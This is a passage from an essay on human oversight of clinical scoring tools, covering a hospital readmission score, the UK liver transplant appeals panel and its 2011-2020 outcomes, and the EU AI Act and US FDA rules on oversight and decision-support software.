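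None of these studies gave staff a plausible score that a patient's circumstances made wrong and counted how many noticed. A hospital could do this in a training session by giving nurses 40 invented patients, putting a decisive fact such as "staying at a shelter" in the notes of 20, and counting how often the nurses changed the list for those 20 and for the others. The second count matters because a nurse who changes the list for every patient would catch every planted error. If nurses did well with ten minutes per patient and badly with one, the hospital would also learn how much time to allow.

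### The National Appeals Panel

Since January 2011, the United Kingdom's National Appeals Panel has considered liver patients who fail the standard criteria for a transplant but whose doctors think they should have one. The panel decides who joins the waiting list, but not who is offered an organ.

A transplant centre sends in the case, and the chair of the Liver Advisory Group or a deputy checks that the panel should hear it. The country has seven centres with one vote each, but the centre making the appeal can't vote, so approval normally takes four of the other six. In planned cases the panel gives its decision within five working days, and in the most urgent ones the centres must respond within 12 hours. (Children's cases go to the two other children's centres.)

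The panel considers a patient's chance of surviving five years with an acceptable quality of life, their risk of dying within a year without a transplant, and whether their quality of life is poor despite the best available treatment. It can therefore take account of suffering that blood tests don't measure.

| Appeals from 2011 to 2020 | Adults | Children | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 139 | 10 | 149 |
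| Approved | 118 | 10 | 128 |
| Declined | 19 | 0 | 19 |
| Withdrawn | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Of the 118 adults the panel approved, 95 had a transplant. After five years, 90% of them were alive, compared with about 83% nationally among adults having a planned first transplant for a standard reason. The criteria alone would therefore have turned away many people who did very well. This doesn't prove that the panel chooses better than the criteria do, because its patients were fairly young (median age 39) and nobody matched them with similar patients from the ordinary list.

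The other 23 adults didn't get a transplant; ten became too ill and two died waiting. Approved patients face the same allocation rules as everyone else, which have included the Transplant Benefit Score since March 2018. Even when the panel puts a 30-year-old with chronic liver disease on the list, the score's five-year limit can keep her ranked low.

The panel also hears only the cases that doctors send, about 15 a year. An approval rate of 86% suggests that doctors choose cases carefully, but also that they might be holding back some that would succeed. The figures leave out patients whose consultants never thought of appealing. Similarly, in the dispute over nH Predict, the reversal rate among people who appeal doesn't show what happened to those who don't.

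Even so, the panel has advantages over a hurried reviewer, because its members start from the patient's file rather than a score and have days to read it in all but the most urgent cases. A nurse with 12 calls to make can't work this way, which is a reason to reserve full appeals for decisions that are rare and hard to undo.

### Patients whom nobody phones

Appeals depend on somebody noticing a problem, so the hospital also has to look for harm that nobody reports. For the readmission score, that means checking on patients below the cut-off, for example by setting aside ten of the about 84 weekly calls for patients chosen at random from that group.

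If 5% of these patients have a serious problem that the score missed, ten calls a week have a 40% chance of finding at least one such patient in a given week and an 87% chance over four weeks. However, ten patients with higher scores go without a call each week. The hospital might accept that for one month in every three.

The nurses' records matter as much as their choice of whom to phone. The score's target counts a patient who died at home the same as one who recovered, and it leaves out returns to other hospitals. A monitoring report that used the same records would repeat both mistakes. To avoid them, the nurses would have to ask about other hospitals, and somebody would have to check the death register. The hospital could then compare the results by housing, language and age, including groups for which the score has no input.

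### Who can change the target?

The people who notice that a target is wrong can seldom change it. A nurse may realise that deaths at home count as successes, but only the company can retrain the model, and the finance director may like the current target because Medicare bases payments on it. If nobody at the hospital is responsible for receiving such complaints, the nurse can only keep correcting the list by hand.

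The liver panel partly addresses this because its chair, who doesn't vote on appeals, normally also leads the Liver Advisory Group, which writes the standard criteria. The person who presides over the exceptions can therefore propose a new rule. Appeals for some conditions, including acute intermittent porphyria (a rare disorder that causes attacks of severe pain), have repeatedly succeeded. Adding these conditions to the criteria would spare future patients the wait for an appeal, and their chances would no longer depend on whether a doctor makes one.

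A hospital could make this routine by requiring the committee to respond whenever nurses override the readmission score five times in a quarter for the same reason. The committee would have to change the score, change the role statement or explain in writing why it will do neither. The long delay in reforming the liver scheme suggests that the committee should have a deadline. The hospital's contract would also need to require the company to announce any change to the target, since an ordinary software update could otherwise make the role statement false without the hospital knowing.

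### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act turns several of these duties into law, but they don't apply yet. Its "high-risk" systems include those for uses listed in Annex III, such as credit assessment, and AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the duties start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. They were due to begin in 2026 and 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late.

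The Act divides the work between the provider, the company that supplies the system, and the deployer, here the hospital. The European Commission's *Article 14* covers the design of human oversight, and its *Article 26* covers the hospital's part.

| Duty | What the Act requires about context | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose (provider) | Complete and clear instructions for use | This hospital's staffing and unwritten practices |
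| Oversight by design (provider) | Overseers can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system | Whether they have the facts that the system lacks |
| Oversight in use (hospital) | Overseers have competence, training, authority and support | How much time they get for each case |
| Data and monitoring (hospital) | Input data suit the purpose, where the hospital controls them, and the hospital suspends a system that may present a risk | An explicit test of accuracy on local patients before use |

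The provider defines the intended purpose in its instructions, sales material and technical documents, according to the definition on artificialintelligenceact.eu. This gives the company's wording a lot of influence. Under the 2026 amendments, a system has a safety function only if the provider intends it to reduce risks to health, safety or property, and a tool meant solely for "service efficiency" has none. A company that sold the readmission score as a way to organise nurses' time could argue that it isn't a safety component. Patients would depend on the calls just as much. (The score might still be high-risk on other grounds, for instance if it counts as a medical device in its own right.)

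The closest thing in the Act to a role statement is the fundamental rights impact assessment. Under the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 27*, a deployer must describe the processes in which it will use the system. The duty falls on public bodies and on private bodies that provide public services, and the European Commission's *Recital 96* gives health care as an example of such a service. But the European Commission's *Article 27* limits the duty to systems that are high-risk because of their use. A hospital would not have to write an assessment for a system that is high-risk only because it is part of a medical device, even though the wards where staff use it may matter just as much.

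Hospitals using Annex III systems must tell people when such a system helps make decisions about them. That could prompt a patient to complain, but Article 26 doesn't provide for an appeal to someone who can change the result.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the law focuses too much on providers and too little on design and context as causes of automation bias. They also examine how hard it would be to enforce a duty to keep people aware of their own bias. A company can put a warning on the screen, but it can't stop a hospital giving one nurse 60 outputs to check in a morning. The hospital's duty to provide "necessary support" might cover that, depending on how courts and regulators interpret it. The 2026 amendments have weakened a related duty that already applied. Organisations once had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but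 now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

### What American guidance requires

US law starts from a different question, whether the software is a medical device. Under a 2016 statute, software that supports clinical decisions is not a device if it meets four criteria. One, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), is that the software must not analyse medical images or certain signals. Another, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is that it must be intended to let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them.

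*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, interprets the criteria. On 6 January 2026, this guidance replaced a 2022 version that critics thought went beyond the statute. It gives many examples of software that counts as a device and software that doesn't, and the FDA's existing policies still apply to device software for patients or caregivers. According to Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, the FDA issued the guidance without asking for public comment, and the document doesn't specifically mention artificial intelligence. The guidance isn't legally binding (Greenberg Traurig, *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*).

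The independent review criterion is sensible, but it does little to reveal missing context. For the homeless man with heart failure, the software could display his age, diagnoses and two past admissions, and a nurse could confirm that they produce a score of 0.22. She would have reviewed the whole basis for the score without learning where he will sleep. A list of what the score leaves out would help her more. The criterion also concerns what the software is intended to let professionals do, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular hospital gives them time to do it.

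Software that meets all four criteria falls outside the FDA's rules for devices, which leaves hospitals to do more of the checking. The day after it issued the guidance, the agency also withdrew its 2017 document on the clinical evaluation of software that is itself a medical device, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). Hospitals must still meet other legal requirements, including the 2024 ban on discrimination through decision-support tools.

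### Evaluating the whole health system

A hospital could check every system separately and still miss their combined effect. Suppose five tools each take 20 minutes a day from the same nurse. The team behind each tool decides that its benefits justify the 20 minutes. Together, the tools take an hour and 40 minutes that she used to spend with patients, and nobody's evaluation includes that total.

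*Algorithmic emergence?* (2025), an analysis of AI in the UK health service, compares the problem to studying a beehive one bee at a time. It argues that concentrating on better models hides how a health service reorganises itself around them. AI works best on the measurable parts of medicine, so health services give those parts more attention and infrastructure. Parts that are harder to measure, such as the patient's experience of illness, may then get less of both, even if every model is accurate.

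Vandemeulebroucke also objects that ethical frameworks usually assess a technology once it exists, so they treat it as inevitable and address only how to use it carefully. The role statement above has the same weakness. It sets conditions for using the readmission score but has no row on whether the money would be better spent on another nurse.

An obvious objection is that such effects are very hard to attribute to one tool. The liver score arrived with the national waiting list, and nH Predict arrived with naviHealth's reviewers, so nobody can cleanly separate their effects. Tracing a gradual shift in a whole health service's priorities to one piece of software would be harder still, and it would be unfair to hold the software's maker responsible without doing so. *Algorithmic emergence?* studies how the parts interact instead of looking for a single "root cause". That is a reasonable way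 to understand a health service, but a regulator deciding whether to withdraw a product needs to know what that product did.

The reply is a strong defence against blame but a much weaker reason not to investigate. The hospital can see that the nurse has lost an hour and 40 minutes without knowing which of the five tools is at fault. It could limit the tools to a combined hour a day and have their owners negotiate how to divide it. If it needs to know what one tool does, it can introduce that tool on a few wards at a time, in random order, and compare them with the wards still waiting. That wouldn't have worked for a national waiting list, but NHS Blood and Transplant could have started the list a year before the new score. This would have provided some evidence about the effect of each, but delayed any benefit from the score by a year.
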